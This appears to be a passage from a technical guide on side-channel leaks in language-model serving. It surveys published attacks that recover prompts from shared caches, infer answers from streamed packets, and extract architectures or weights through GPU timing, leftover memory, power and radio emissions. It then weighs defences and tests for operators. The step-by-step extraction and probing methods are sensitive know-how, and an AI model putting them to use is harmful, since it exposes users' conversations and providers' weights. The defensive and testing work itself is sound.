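A quota could at most slow the listener's preparation. McDonald and Bar Or sent up to 21,716 queries per model to train and test their classifiers, which would take three days under the earlier example's quota of 10,000 requests a day. Weiss and colleagues took their training data from a public collection, so they didn't need to query the service for it.

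A quota is more effective against the theft of a speculation store, because the attacker has to generate text for hours. But most early queries reveal something new. Wei and colleagues' best strategy extracted 35,000 sequences in the first 20 minutes, so cutting a user's time from three hours to 20 minutes would have reduced the number extracted by a factor of less than six. If the store contains customers' conversations, losing even those 35,000 sequences is a serious disclosure.

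## Testing shared and nearby hardware

A co-tenant on the same machine mostly measures running times, which depend on a dense layer's shape and not on its weights, so attacks from this position mainly reveal architecture. An observer with physical access measures power draw or radio emissions, which vary with the numbers the chip is processing and so can reveal weights.

### Architecture from a shared machine

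Cloud customers who rent parts of the same processor usually have their own cores, but the cores share a large cache. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack that uses this cache to monitor a neural network's matrix multiplications. The software library that does the multiplication cuts each matrix into blocks and calls the same function for every block. If a block covers 128 rows, an attacker who counts five calls knows that the matrix has between 513 and 640 rows.

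To count the calls, the spy fills the part of the cache where the function's code belongs with their own data, waits a moment, and times how long the data takes to read back. A slow read suggests that the other program has called the function and pushed the data out. The attack needed no administrator rights and reduced the possible designs of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, to a short list, but it didn't recover any weights. It mainly threatens models that run on ordinary processors, because when a GPU does the multiplication, the processor's cache shows at most the calls that start the GPU's work.

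Programs that share a GPU can slow one another down, and these slowdowns also leak information. Anwar and colleagues summarize two such attacks. *Leaky DNN* inferred a network's layers during training from the delays when the GPU switched between programs. Liu and colleagues distinguished five architectures by timing the attacker's own GPU operations. Training repeats nearly the same steps thousands of times, so it probably gives cleaner measurements than a model server whose batches keep changing.

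A simpler route is to use a profiling tool, which supplied the GPU data behind InferNet. Anwar and colleagues ran NVIDIA's nvprof as an ordinary user on two machines, one with a Tesla T4 and one with a Quadro RTX 8000. Ten of their 90 candidate models were language models, including versions of BERT and GPT. For the 60 candidates built with PyTorch, the best classifiers picked the right model almost every time using only three measurements of two GPU operations.

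However, the attacker in this experiment had the target model as an executable file and profiled it while running it. The experiment therefore shows what a customer can learn from a sealed copy of a model, not what one tenant can learn by watching another's program. The result applies directly to a company that ships its model to customers' machines, but it applies to a company that keeps the model on its own server only if other users can observe the server's operations with their tools.

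The best classifier given only cruder system readings, such as clock speed, power draw and temperature, still identified 61 percent of the PyTorch models. Anwar and colleagues suspect that these readings partly reflected conditions during the experiment, so the figure might not hold elsewhere. They also warn that cloud platforms differ in whether they restrict profiling to administrators, and that older toolkits may still work inside containers.

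Tenants with separate GPUs may still share other hardware. *Spy in the GPU-Box* (Dutta et al., 2022) demonstrated attacks across NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in an NVIDIA DGX-1 server. A program on one GPU can read another GPU's memory, so it can time that GPU's cache, much as Cache Telepathy timed the processor's. The attacks identified which application was running on the other GPU and estimated the number of neurons in a small network's hidden layer. This is far less information than the design of a large language model, but it is enough to make testing between tenants on separate GPUs worthwhile.

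### Data the attacker can simply read

*LeftoverLocals*, a vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits published in 2024, let a co-tenant recover a chatbot's answers by reading leftover data directly, not through a side channel. GPU programs keep intermediate results in a small, fast memory inside the chip. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. The researchers attacked an open model with 7 billion parameters by reading the inputs to its final layer and using that layer's weights to work out which tokens came next.

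An attacker who reads leftover memory gets the secret itself, so this leak needs a different test and a different fix. A single read can disclose part of someone's conversation, and clearing the memory removes the leak.

The same distinction applies to an attacker who can attach probes to the machine. The processor sends data to the GPU over a connection called the PCIe bus. Anwar and colleagues cite an attack named Hermes, which recovered complete models, including all their weights, by recording traffic on that bus. This worked only because the traffic was unencrypted.

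Encrypting the data would leave a side channel, because the attacker could still see which memory addresses the GPU reads and writes, and when. Hu and colleagues used these access patterns in their attack, DeepSniffer. They assumed the attacker had physical access to an edge device, which runs the model outside a data centre, such as the computer in a car. If one layer writes to an address and a later layer reads from it, the first must feed the second. The amount of data read and written gives the sizes of the layers.

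Hu and colleagues tested image classifiers on an NVIDIA K40 GPU. The recovered sequence of layers had about 2 errors per 100 layers for VGG16 and 13 for NASNet, which has a much more complicated structure. These error rates may be too low, because the researchers used a profiling tool instead of the probes. When they added 30 percent random noise to the amounts of data read and written, the error rate on their validation networks rose from 8 to 16 per 100 layers.

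They also measured how much a leaked architecture helps an attacker manipulate a classifier. The attacker altered images slightly to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. This succeeded 75.9 percent of the time when the attacker developed the alterations on substitute models with the recovered architecture, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 percent without knowledge of the architecture.

### How a physical signal reveals a weight

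A chip draws slightly more power when more of the bits it handles are ones, or when more of them change. The difference is tiny, but an attacker who knows the inputs can find it by a method called correlation analysis:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record the power draw or radio signal each time. Each recording is called a trace.
2. Guess a value for one weight.
3. For every input, calculate the product the chip would get with that weight, and predict the signal from the number of ones in the product.
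4. Compare the predictions with the traces.
5. Repeat for every possible value, and keep the one whose predictions match best.

Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker tries three candidates with four inputs. For the input 3, the product is 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the predicted signal is 4.

| Input | Measured signal | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Ones if the weight is 11 |
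|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Correlation with the signal | | 0.06 | 0.998 | −0.26 |

The right guess stands out after four traces because this example has almost no noise. On a real chip, thousands of other operations contribute to the signal, so the attacker needs many more traces.

The method is practical because a chip often computes a sum in steps, multiplying the first weight by the first input, then adding the second weight times the second input, and so on. Once the attacker knows the first weight, only the second is unknown in the next step. Nine 8-bit weights therefore take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. If the attacker could see only the finished sum, there would be 256⁹ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹.

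### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used correlation analysis on two microcontrollers, the small chips that control everyday devices. One was an 8-bit ATmega328P, whose package they opened, and the other was a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They placed an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and gave the chip known inputs. Their largest network had three hidden layers with 16 neurons in total.

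The neurons ran one after another, so the researchers could count them in a trace by eye. They identified each neuron's activation function, the final step that shapes its output, by how long it took. On the ATmega328P, the simplest function took about 6 microseconds and the slowest about 814. Recovering individual weights to within about 0.01 took around 1,000 traces, and twice as many on the Cortex-M3. In one case they got 0.8906 instead of 0.89. A model with errors that small would probably work almost as well as the original, although a cryptographic key would be useless.

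Batina and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, using known weights to recover the input from a single trace. This works because the chip multiplies the same input by many known weights. The method needs at least 40 neurons in the first hidden layer, which most networks have. A physical observer could in principle use it to recover customers' data from an open-weight model. However, the demonstration used an ATmega328P, which does one multiplication at a time, while a GPU does thousands at once.

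That parallel work is the main obstacle on GPUs. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers with GPUs that companies build into products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks and put a probe beside the capacitors that smooth the GPU's power supply. They assumed the attacker already knew the architecture and had an identical board to practise on.

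The researchers targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces collected over ten days and about six minutes of computing per weight. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer with at most 3 million traces. They stopped there because in deeper layers the Orin Nano's GPU adds four products before it stores a result, which leaves about 4 billion combinations to try. They lacked the resources to extract the whole model, but considered this "not beyond a well-founded commercial or state attacker".

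In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU units that perform most of the computation in large models. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Their signal model sums the activity of 32 threads that run in step, whereas *BarraCUDA* followed a single thread. They also combined signals from different moments that depend on the same weight, and in one case 10,000 traces were then enough.

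The typical gain is less clear. *Kraken* gives an average of 300,000 traces per weight in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. *BarraCUDA* averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, although *Kraken* puts its requirement in the millions. *Kraken*'s target was harder, since the GPU ran at a higher clock speed and used Tensor Cores. The attacker also had to choose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that the stored result depended on one weight.

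### What an antenna picked up from a language model

The second half of *Kraken* concerns Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, running on an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. Horvath and colleagues used an antenna to record radio emissions from the unmodified card, first at 25 centimetres and then at one metre through a pane of glass.

The researchers tried to recover three weights, one from each of the three matrices that the first layer uses for attention. The GPU adds eight products before it stores a result, so they assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven weights in the sum. That left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They fed the model 4,000 different inputs, recorded each 500 times from a metre away, and ranked the possible values.

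The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, so an attacker who always took the top candidate would have got only one of the three weights right. By chance, the correct value would land in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal was probably real. But the paper presents these three weights as examples, and the correct values for other weights may have ranked lower.

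The rest of the far-field experiment involved only detection. Each generated token produced its own burst, so the number of tokens was easy to see, and larger batches made the bursts longer. The researchers also compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it took random values, and found a statistical difference. This shows that the weight affects the signal, but not that anyone could work out the weight's value from it. An attacker can't run this comparison on the victim's model, because it requires changing the weight.

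Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the far-field leak is "not yet practical". The biggest gap is the assumption of seven known weights. They propose keeping the rest of the sum fixed so that the attacker can guess it as a single number, but this still leaves up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight. The attacker must also control the numbers that enter the layer, but a user of a language model can choose only tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers.

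The measurement took 2 million traces. An attacker who had to send the known inputs through an API would need at least that many requests, which would take at least 200 days under the earlier example's quota of 10,000 a day. A quota can therefore slow a physical attack on a hosted model, but it doesn't protect a device in the attacker's possession or stop an attacker who uses an antenna only to count tokens.

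### How far this is from a data centre

| Attack | Access | Hardware | Model | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cache Telepathy* | Ordinary program on the same processor | Server processor | Two image classifiers | Short list of architectures |
| Anwar and colleagues | Ordinary user who runs the model and can profile it | Tesla T4, Quadro RTX 8000 | 90 candidates, ten of them language models | Which candidate it was |
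| Hu and colleagues | Probes on the buses (emulated) | NVIDIA K40 | Image classifiers | Architecture, with some errors |
| Batina and colleagues | Probe close to the chip | Two microcontrollers | Up to 16 hidden neurons | Architecture and approximate weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Probe, with heat sink removed | Two Jetson boards | Image classifier with millions of parameters | 9,564 and 316 parameters |
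| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, near field | Probe close to the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer network | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, far field | Antenna one metre away | RTX 4090 | Llama 3.2 1B | One weight, given seven others |

No remote co-tenant recovered a language model's weights in these attacks. It may still be possible, but a tester who reported that risk would be reporting a conjecture.

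The most obvious difference between these experiments and a commercial language model is size. At *BarraCUDA*'s six minutes per weight, extracting the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would take one computer about 800,000 years, even if the attacker already had perfect traces. A rich attacker could shorten this by dividing the work among many computers. The attacker may also not need the whole model. Many companies fine-tune an open model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Horvath and colleagues point out that only the add-on is then secret. Extracting an add-on with 20 million weights would take about a year on 230 computers.

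Traces are also harder to collect in a data centre. The Jetson Orin Nano's GPU has eight processing units, and an H100 has 132. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect that an attack on a large GPU might need several probes, and splitting a model over eight GPUs multiplies that number. The antenna experiment had one GPU at a known distance, whereas a rack holds many GPUs of the same type that emit signals at similar frequencies. They also sit inside metal cases, and metal shielding blocks the far-field signal.

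Batching alone gives little protection when the attacker knows every input in the batch. *BarraCUDA* tested this case, and increasing the batch from one image to 16 raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000. *Kraken* used a batch of 128 copies of the same input. On a public service, most of the batch consists of other users' prompts, which add noise because the attacker can't use them to make predictions. A server with little traffic loses this protection, because an attacker's request may run alone.

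How the operator divides the hardware matters more for the co-tenant. Under time-slicing, tenants take turns on a whole GPU, so each can notice when another has used it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU mode gives each tenant a separate share of the processing units, cache and memory. This should block attacks that depend on sharing those parts, but the tenants still share one power supply. A company that rents a whole machine has no co-tenants on it. Many companies already serve large models this way because the models fill the GPUs.

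RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks potential thieves in five levels: amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, crime syndicates and insiders, routine operations by the most capable states, and those states' top-priority operations. *BarraCUDA* estimates that a full extraction would take a well-funded company or a state, which puts it towards the upper end of that scale, even though the target is a small image classifier on a board the attacker owns. *Kraken* has since made the measurements more efficient, but its far-field results don't bring a data-centre model within a criminal group's reach.

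An attacker who can open a server in a data centre usually has easier options, such as copying the weights from its disk. Physical side channels become more attractive when encryption blocks those routes, as in confidential computing, or when the attacker can buy the device. A company that puts a valuable model into a camera has to assume that someone will take one apart, and extracting the weights from one camera reveals those used in every camera of that type.

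### A test from the neighbour's position

An operator can check what a co-tenant would see without reproducing any of these attacks. The tester needs an ordinary account wherever a co-tenant could run code, such as in another container or on another GPU in the same server. From there, a small program repeats a short GPU job, records how long each run takes, and saves every counter the account can read.

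Meanwhile, the tester runs two models of different shapes on the serving side, one per session, in random order and with the same set of prompts. The tester then trains a classifier on some of the sessions and uses it to predict which model was running in the others. With 100 test sessions split evenly between the two models, random guessing would get 66 or more right less than once in a thousand tries. As a control, the tester can compare two sets of sessions with the same model, which the classifier shouldn't be able to tell apart.

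A positive result means that a neighbour can distinguish these two models, not that they could reconstruct an unknown one. That result matters only if the architecture is secret. To check for leaks of customers' activity, the tester should repeat the experiment with one model and two kinds of prompt. As with the cache audit, if the result is negative on a busy server, the tester should repeat the test at a quiet hour.

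Data left in GPU memory needs a separate test. One account fills the memory with a recognizable pattern and stops. A second account then starts a program on the same GPU and searches the memory it receives for that pattern before writing anything there. The test has to include the small memory inside the chip, since a search of the main GPU memory would have missed LeftoverLocals. It should also cover a program that crashes, because software that clears memory on a normal exit may not do so after a crash. Finding the first account's pattern once is enough to report a leak, without statistics.

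Physical attacks are hard for most operators to test, and a failed attempt with cheap equipment wouldn't show much. It makes more sense to establish who could get close enough to the hardware to attempt an attack. A company that rents its servers will have to ask the cloud provider for some of this information, and should keep the answers in writing.

| Question | What to check | Cause for concern |
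|---|---|---|
| Who can run code on the same host? | Other customers, colleagues' notebooks, plug-ins, and code that AI agents write and run | Anyone who isn't entitled to see the model's design or users' prompts |
| Who can run code on the same GPU, or on one linked to it? | Time-slicing, partitions, and whether programs can reach other GPUs' memory | Tenants who take turns on one GPU, or GPUs with open links between tenants |
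| Which counters can an ordinary user read? | Try the profiler and the monitoring tool from every container. On Linux, NVIDIA's driver lists the setting RmProfilingAdminOnly, which should be 1 | Names or running times of another user's GPU operations, or frequent readings of power and clock speed |
| Does the system clear memory between users? | The pattern test, after a normal exit and after a crash | Any part of the pattern |
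| Can anyone read traffic inside the machine? | Whether data between processor and GPU is encrypted, and who could attach a device to the bus | Readable weights on a machine that outsiders can open |
| Who can reach the machines? | Data-centre staff, repair contractors, other companies with racks in the same room, and whoever receives discarded hardware | Unsupervised access, or equipment that nobody inspects after a repair |
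| Does the model leave the building? | Devices sold to customers, and servers on customers' premises | Secret weights on hardware that an attacker can buy |

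## Choosing defences and counting their cost

A defence against a side channel can stop customers from sharing the resource that leaks, hide the signal, add noise to it, or limit how many measurements an observer can take. Quotas and restricted token scores limit the measurements, but they can't protect a secret that one request reveals, such as whether the law firm's contract is in the cache. A provider has to separate its customers' caches or hide cache hits to protect that kind of secret.

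### A separate cache for each tenant

Salting the cache prevents hits between tenants. Addagada derives each tenant's salt from the tenant's identity and a secret key on the server, which adds only 1.3 microseconds of processor time per request.

The real cost is repeated work. If 40 tenants use the same system prompt, the server has to compute and store it 40 times. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, give a formula for how much capacity this takes away:

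capacity with sharing / capacity with separate caches = 1 + hp / w

Here h is the share of requests that lose a cached opening, p is the GPU time to compute that opening, and w is the average GPU time per request when all users share the cache. The measured overheads vary widely because h, p and server load all vary.

| Measured by | Conditions | Effect of separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Time to first token 2 to 9% longer |
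| Same | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8 to 39% longer |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1, long conversations | 118% longer |
| Sun and Xiao, *Isonomy* | Two servers at full load | 5.5% less throughput |
| Same | A workload with more reuse between accounts | 20% less throughput |
| Yan and Zhang | 64 tenants with one shared opening, 8 requests a second | 88 milliseconds instead of 86 |
| Same | 16 requests a second | 1,858 milliseconds instead of 542 |

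The last two rows show why a provider should measure the delay at its busiest hour. At 8 requests a second, the GPU had spare capacity, so the repeated work delayed hardly anyone. At 16, the GPU could no longer keep up and requests queued.

Separate caches don't protect users who share one from each other. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao placed an attacker in the victim's own account on a system with one cache per account. The attacker picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Providers can limit each cache to a smaller group. According to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic now separates caches by workspace instead of by organization.

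Salting also doesn't protect a semantic cache, which matches similar questions rather than identical text. As Addagada points out, the provider has to keep a separate index for each tenant instead.

Giving each tenant its own GPUs goes further, because tenants then share no queue, batch or GPU memory. But the tenant has to pay for idle time, so a GPU that is busy 20 percent of the time costs five times as much per unit of work as one that is always busy. Dedicated GPUs also don't protect against an eavesdropper who may be watching the network that carries the answers.

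### Sharing only the harmless part

Much of the reuse between tenants comes from text that isn't secret, such as a system prompt at the start of every customer's requests. A customer learns nothing about the others from a cache hit on that text. Addagada therefore proposes leaving the common opening unsalted and adding the salt at the first block where prompts differ. The hash chain then keeps everything after that point private.

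Addagada estimates that this scheme keeps 93 percent of the time saved by full sharing when a 2,000-token common opening is followed by 119 private tokens. With a 1,500-token opening, the estimate is 63 percent. Addagada extrapolated these figures from timings of full hits and misses, since nobody had built the scheme. The salt field in vLLM applies from the first block, so an operator would have to modify the engine to implement it.

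*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* provides some experimental support for sharing only a fixed system prompt. In its tests, with a system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, a cache restricted in this way delivered the first token slightly sooner than SafeKV, the more elaborate system the paper proposes.

SafeKV tries to find out which other text is safe to share. It treats every new cache block as private until a background process has checked it:

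1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as telephone numbers.
2. A small language model looks for personal information that the rules miss.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model reads the text along with the recent conversation.

Fewer than 8 percent of requests reached the last step, and none waited for the checks. In long conversations, separate caches raised the time to first token by 50 percent for Qwen3-235B and 118 percent for DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12 and 34 percent. Its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

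Whatever the checks wrongly pass still leaks. The small model was about 97 percent accurate on simple prompts but only about 50 percent on longer ones where the context mattered. The main model can correct only the cases the small model flags as uncertain. The checks also look mainly for personal data, so they might pass an unreleased product design that doesn't name anyone.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry, without reading the text. When another user's prompt matches someone else's entries, it marks the last entry that matched. From then on, only users who have their own entries beyond that point can reuse the cache past it. Users can therefore still share a cached system prompt but not the private text that follows it. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 percent more cache reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with separate caches.

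They also state that the system doesn't protect a secret in the first cache entry, or one that an attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has reused it. In four collections of prompts, their simulated attacker recovered a secret on the first attempt in 1.5 to 5 percent of cases. That low rate is reassuring when an attacker has to guess, but it doesn't help the law firm, because the competitor already has the contract. The competitor's first attempt is therefore correct, and the cache reveals the match.

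### Delaying a hit until it looks like a miss

A server can also keep one shared cache and delay the answer when a request hits it. This still saves GPU work, but the customer no longer gets a faster answer.

The length of the delay matters. Yan and Zhang first drew each delay at random from recent response times for misses. This added only 10 milliseconds on average, but a classifier could still tell hits from misses, with a score of 0.67 where 0.5 is guessing. The attacker's own misses were slower than typical ones, so the server still returned some delayed hits too early. When the server held every response until at least the 97th percentile of miss times, plus a margin, the score fell to 0.53 and the average delay rose to 35 milliseconds.

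The server also has to delay the whole answer by the same amount. If it holds only the first token while the model keeps generating, the next few tokens arrive with it in a burst that reveals the delay.

With several servers, even the right delay on one machine isn't enough to hide a cache hit, because a gateway often sends a request to whichever machine has cached its opening. The request then joins a different queue than it would have after a miss. In *Isonomy*, the gateway works out where the request would have gone without the hit, predicts when its first token would have been ready there, and releases the token at about that time. This hides hits even between requests from one account.

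At full load on two servers, *Isonomy* kept 98.4 percent of the throughput of unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5 percent for a separate cache per account. It added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th percentile of the time to first token. In Sun and Xiao's tests, simple padding needed between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request to give adequate protection.

When the provider hides a cache hit, it must also report the cached-token count and charge the price of a miss, so customers lose the discount on that hit. The design also assumes that customers can't detect each other's load. A company with one or two GPUs should test that assumption before relying on this defence.

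### What Mirage's proof covers

Mirage delays responses only when a user's requests look like probing. It counts how many different continuations each user has tried after the same sensitive opening. Once a user exceeds the default limit of one, the gateway delays responses to the slow end of the range of response times for cache misses. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced the success rate of a token-guessing attack from 92.4 to 0.2 percent, while the median time to first token for public prompts stayed within 1.5 percent of normal.

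The proof gives a minimum number of guesses for recovering an unknown secret. For near-certain recovery, it simplifies to

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

where k is the number of guesses, N is how many of them the system answers without a delay, H is the attacker's uncertainty in bits, and δ measures how far delayed hits and misses still differ. It treats each undelayed guess as revealing at most one bit.

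Yan and Zhang measured δ at about 0.06. An unknown eight-digit account number has 26.6 bits of uncertainty, so with one undelayed guess the bound is about 430 guesses. A real attacker would probably need far more, since most guesses at an account number reveal almost nothing. But 430 is all that the proof guarantees, and even that depends on a measured δ. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63, which the paper's conversion turns into a δ of 0.26. The bound then falls to about 100. (Part of that score may be chance, because the paper counts a deviation from 0.5 in either direction as success.)

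The proof also assumes that the system has marked the opening as sensitive, counts all the guesses together and is already delaying the answers. The observer is an ordinary API customer who times the answers to their own requests. Yan and Zhang exclude anyone who watches network traffic, has privileged access to the server or uses a hardware side channel.

The bound does not protect the law firm's contract. A competitor who thinks the contract is equally likely to be in the cache or not has one bit of uncertainty. With H and N both equal to 1, the minimum is a single guess. A provider can set the allowance to zero, but then every request with a sensitive opening is slow. In one test, that raised the time to first token for a legitimate first visit from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

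### False alarms and patient attackers

Before relying on a defence that reacts to probing, an operator should replay a day of ordinary traffic through it and count how many requests it slows down. The operator should then probe it slowly, first from one test account and then from many.

Mirage does badly on ordinary traffic if all users share one allowance. When many users asked different questions about the same sensitive document, it delayed 93 percent of the requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. With separate allowances it delayed none, but only in a simulation.

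Separate allowances may still cause false alarms for a single user. Under the published formula, each new question adds 1 to a score that decays by 0.5 percent a second, and the delay starts when the score exceeds 1. A second question about the same document ten minutes later brings the score to 1.05, so the user gets a slow answer.

A provider could raise the limit to 1.5 to avoid this, but then an attacker could make a new guess about every 220 seconds without triggering the delay. That allows two guesses within a cache lifetime of five minutes, and almost 400 within 24 hours. Yan and Zhang tested slow probing under conditions that favoured the attacker, with the score reset before each guess and the victim's text never leaving the cache. The attack succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. They argue that other traffic would normally push the text out of the cache during the waits, which is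 plausible on a busy server but less plausible on a quiet one that keeps cached text for a long time.

If each account has its own allowance, an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 undelayed guesses. A shared allowance prevents this but slows down ordinary users. Yan and Zhang make anonymous visitors share an allowance, which helps only if authenticated accounts are hard to open.

SafeKV has a similar safeguard for text it has wrongly shared. It divides the number of different users who hit a cache block by the total number of hits. One account that hits a block 50 times gives a ratio of 0.02, and 50 accounts that hit it once each give a ratio of 1. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* describes the trigger inconsistently. In its design section, a block becomes private when the ratio rises, but in its security analysis, this happens when the ratio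 falls. A trigger for low ratios would miss the 50 accounts, while one for high ratios would miss the single account and could also react to 50 colleagues opening the same new document.

Ordinary traffic can also reduce the benefit of CacheSolidarity. If someone's prompt matches only the first half of a common system prompt, CacheSolidarity marks the midpoint, and each later user without their own copy has to recompute the second half. CacheSolidarity also turns off its protection when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time. During those periods, an attack that reads the order of the answers, as PromptPeek does, could still work on an engine that serves cached prompts first.

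### Why random delay doesn't close the channel

By the earlier formula, doubling the noise quadruples the number of measurements needed to detect a timing gap. To double the 20 milliseconds of noise in that example, a server could delay each answer by a random time between 0 and 120 milliseconds. The squares of independent noise sources add, so the delay needs a standard deviation of 34.6 milliseconds. Answers then arrive 60 milliseconds later on average.

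| Timing gap | Measurements per group, 20 ms of noise | Measurements per group, 40 ms of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 44 milliseconds | 6 | 22 |
| 0.7 milliseconds | 21,000 | 85,000 |

Making an attacker collect 100 times as many measurements would require adding delays that average about 345 milliseconds, nearly eight times the time a cache hit on 1,000 tokens saves. An attacker who collected enough measurements could still detect the timing difference.

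Random delay looks more useful against cache probes, because an attacker gets only one clean measurement per guess, but it doesn't hide long documents. The law firm's contract creates a gap of 117 milliseconds. Even with the noise doubled, an attacker would detect that gap from one request about 77 percent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

In Addagada's simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of one timing attack from 100 percent to less than 1 percent. But that attack succeeded only if a series of timings closely matched the victim's pattern. The simulated gap between cache hits and misses was 45 milliseconds, more than twice the noise, so an attacker who looked at individual timings would still have spotted many of the hits. When the cache was cleared at the end of each session instead, the same attack still succeeded 19.5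 percent of the time, because the attacker could probe while the session was open.

### Hiding the shape of a streamed answer

None of these cache defences affects a listener on the network, who relies on the size or timing of packets. After Weiss's team reported their attack on streamed answers, Cloudflare, which runs models and relays traffic to other providers, began varying packet sizes by adding a field named "p" to every streamed message and filling it with a string of random length. Customers didn't have to change their software, because programs that read the answer can ignore the extra field.

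Cloudflare doesn't report the overhead of its defence. In its published example, the strings it adds to messages are 2 to 37 characters long and average 19, which is small compared with the hundred or so bytes the messages already carry.

Random padding hides individual token lengths but doesn't change the number or timing of the messages. The random lengths also average out over a long answer, so a listener can estimate its total length. Padding every message to the same size is better, because the size then reveals nothing. If the service uses speculative decoding and sends several tokens at once, the fixed size has to fit the largest burst.

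Grouping tokens gives the listener fewer measurements. At 50 tokens a second, a service that sends ten at a time delays the first text by 180 milliseconds and updates the screen five times a second. But McDonald and Bar Or's results for Google's models showed that grouping isn't enough on its own.

The server can also hide the timing by sending messages of equal size at a steady rate. If a model generates 50 tokens a second on average and the server sends two tokens every 50 milliseconds, or 40 a second, a 300-token answer takes 7.5 seconds instead of 6. When the model falls behind, the server sends an empty message of the same size. It can also keep sending empty messages after the answer ends, until the total time reaches a multiple of five seconds. This hides the exact length without making the reader wait.

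Steady release also hides the bursts of speculative decoding from customers, including any trying to copy a speculation store, but it gives up some of the speed speculation was meant to provide. A service that doesn't need streaming can send each answer in one padded piece.

### Protecting the hardware

Restricting the GPU's performance counters to administrators prevents a co-tenant from reading the names and running times of another program's operations. Developers lose a useful tool on those machines, and a co-tenant can still time their own jobs. Partitioning the GPU makes those timings less informative, but it limits the size of the model, since one that fills 70 gigabytes can't run in a fraction of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

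Confidential computing protects weights and prompts from the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, and a GPU that supports this mode also encrypts its traffic with the processor. Before sending weights or prompts, their owner asks for an attestation report, a signed statement of the machine's hardware and software. An administrator who copies the memory, or someone who records traffic between the processor and the GPU, gets only encrypted data.

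Encryption and decryption take time, mostly when data moves between the processor and the GPU. The delay should be small for a model that stays loaded, since only prompts and answers need to move, but larger for a server that keeps moving cached prompts in and out of the GPU. An operator should measure it with real traffic.

Researchers published several physical attacks on this protection in 2025. *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* each describe a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a server's processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can replace or replay encrypted data. In the other two, an attacker who records the traffic can recognize repeated values, because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text.

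*TEE.fail* used this to recover keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and an owner who trusts the forged report may hand over the weights directly. The attack also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. These attacks require somebody to open the server, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against that kind of physical access.

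Encryption can't stop the emissions that Horvath's team measured in *Kraken* in 2026, because a GPU has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. The defences are shielding and restricted access, though an attack using these emissions isn't yet practical in a data centre.

Confidential computing doesn't change what a customer or a network listener can see. The shared cache runs inside the protected machine and responds as quickly as before.

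### Matching defences to observers

| Observer | What works | What doesn't help | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying API customer | Separate caches, or delayed hits with matching token counts and prices. Quotas and restricted token scores against slow extractions | Packet padding, confidential computing | Prompts of people who share a cache, and other customers' load on a small server |
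| Listener on the network | Messages of equal size at a steady rate, or answers sent in one padded piece | Quotas, separate caches, dedicated GPUs, confidential computing | When a conversation takes place, and its approximate length |
| Co-tenant running code on the same hardware | A machine of one's own. Otherwise GPU partitions, closed counters and cleared memory | Cache salts, packet padding, API quotas | With partitions, whatever shows through the shared power supply |
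| Someone with physical access | Locked racks, shielding, and inspection after repairs. Confidential computing against simple copying | Cache salts, packet padding | Power draw and emissions, and the contents of memory if someone inserts a board |

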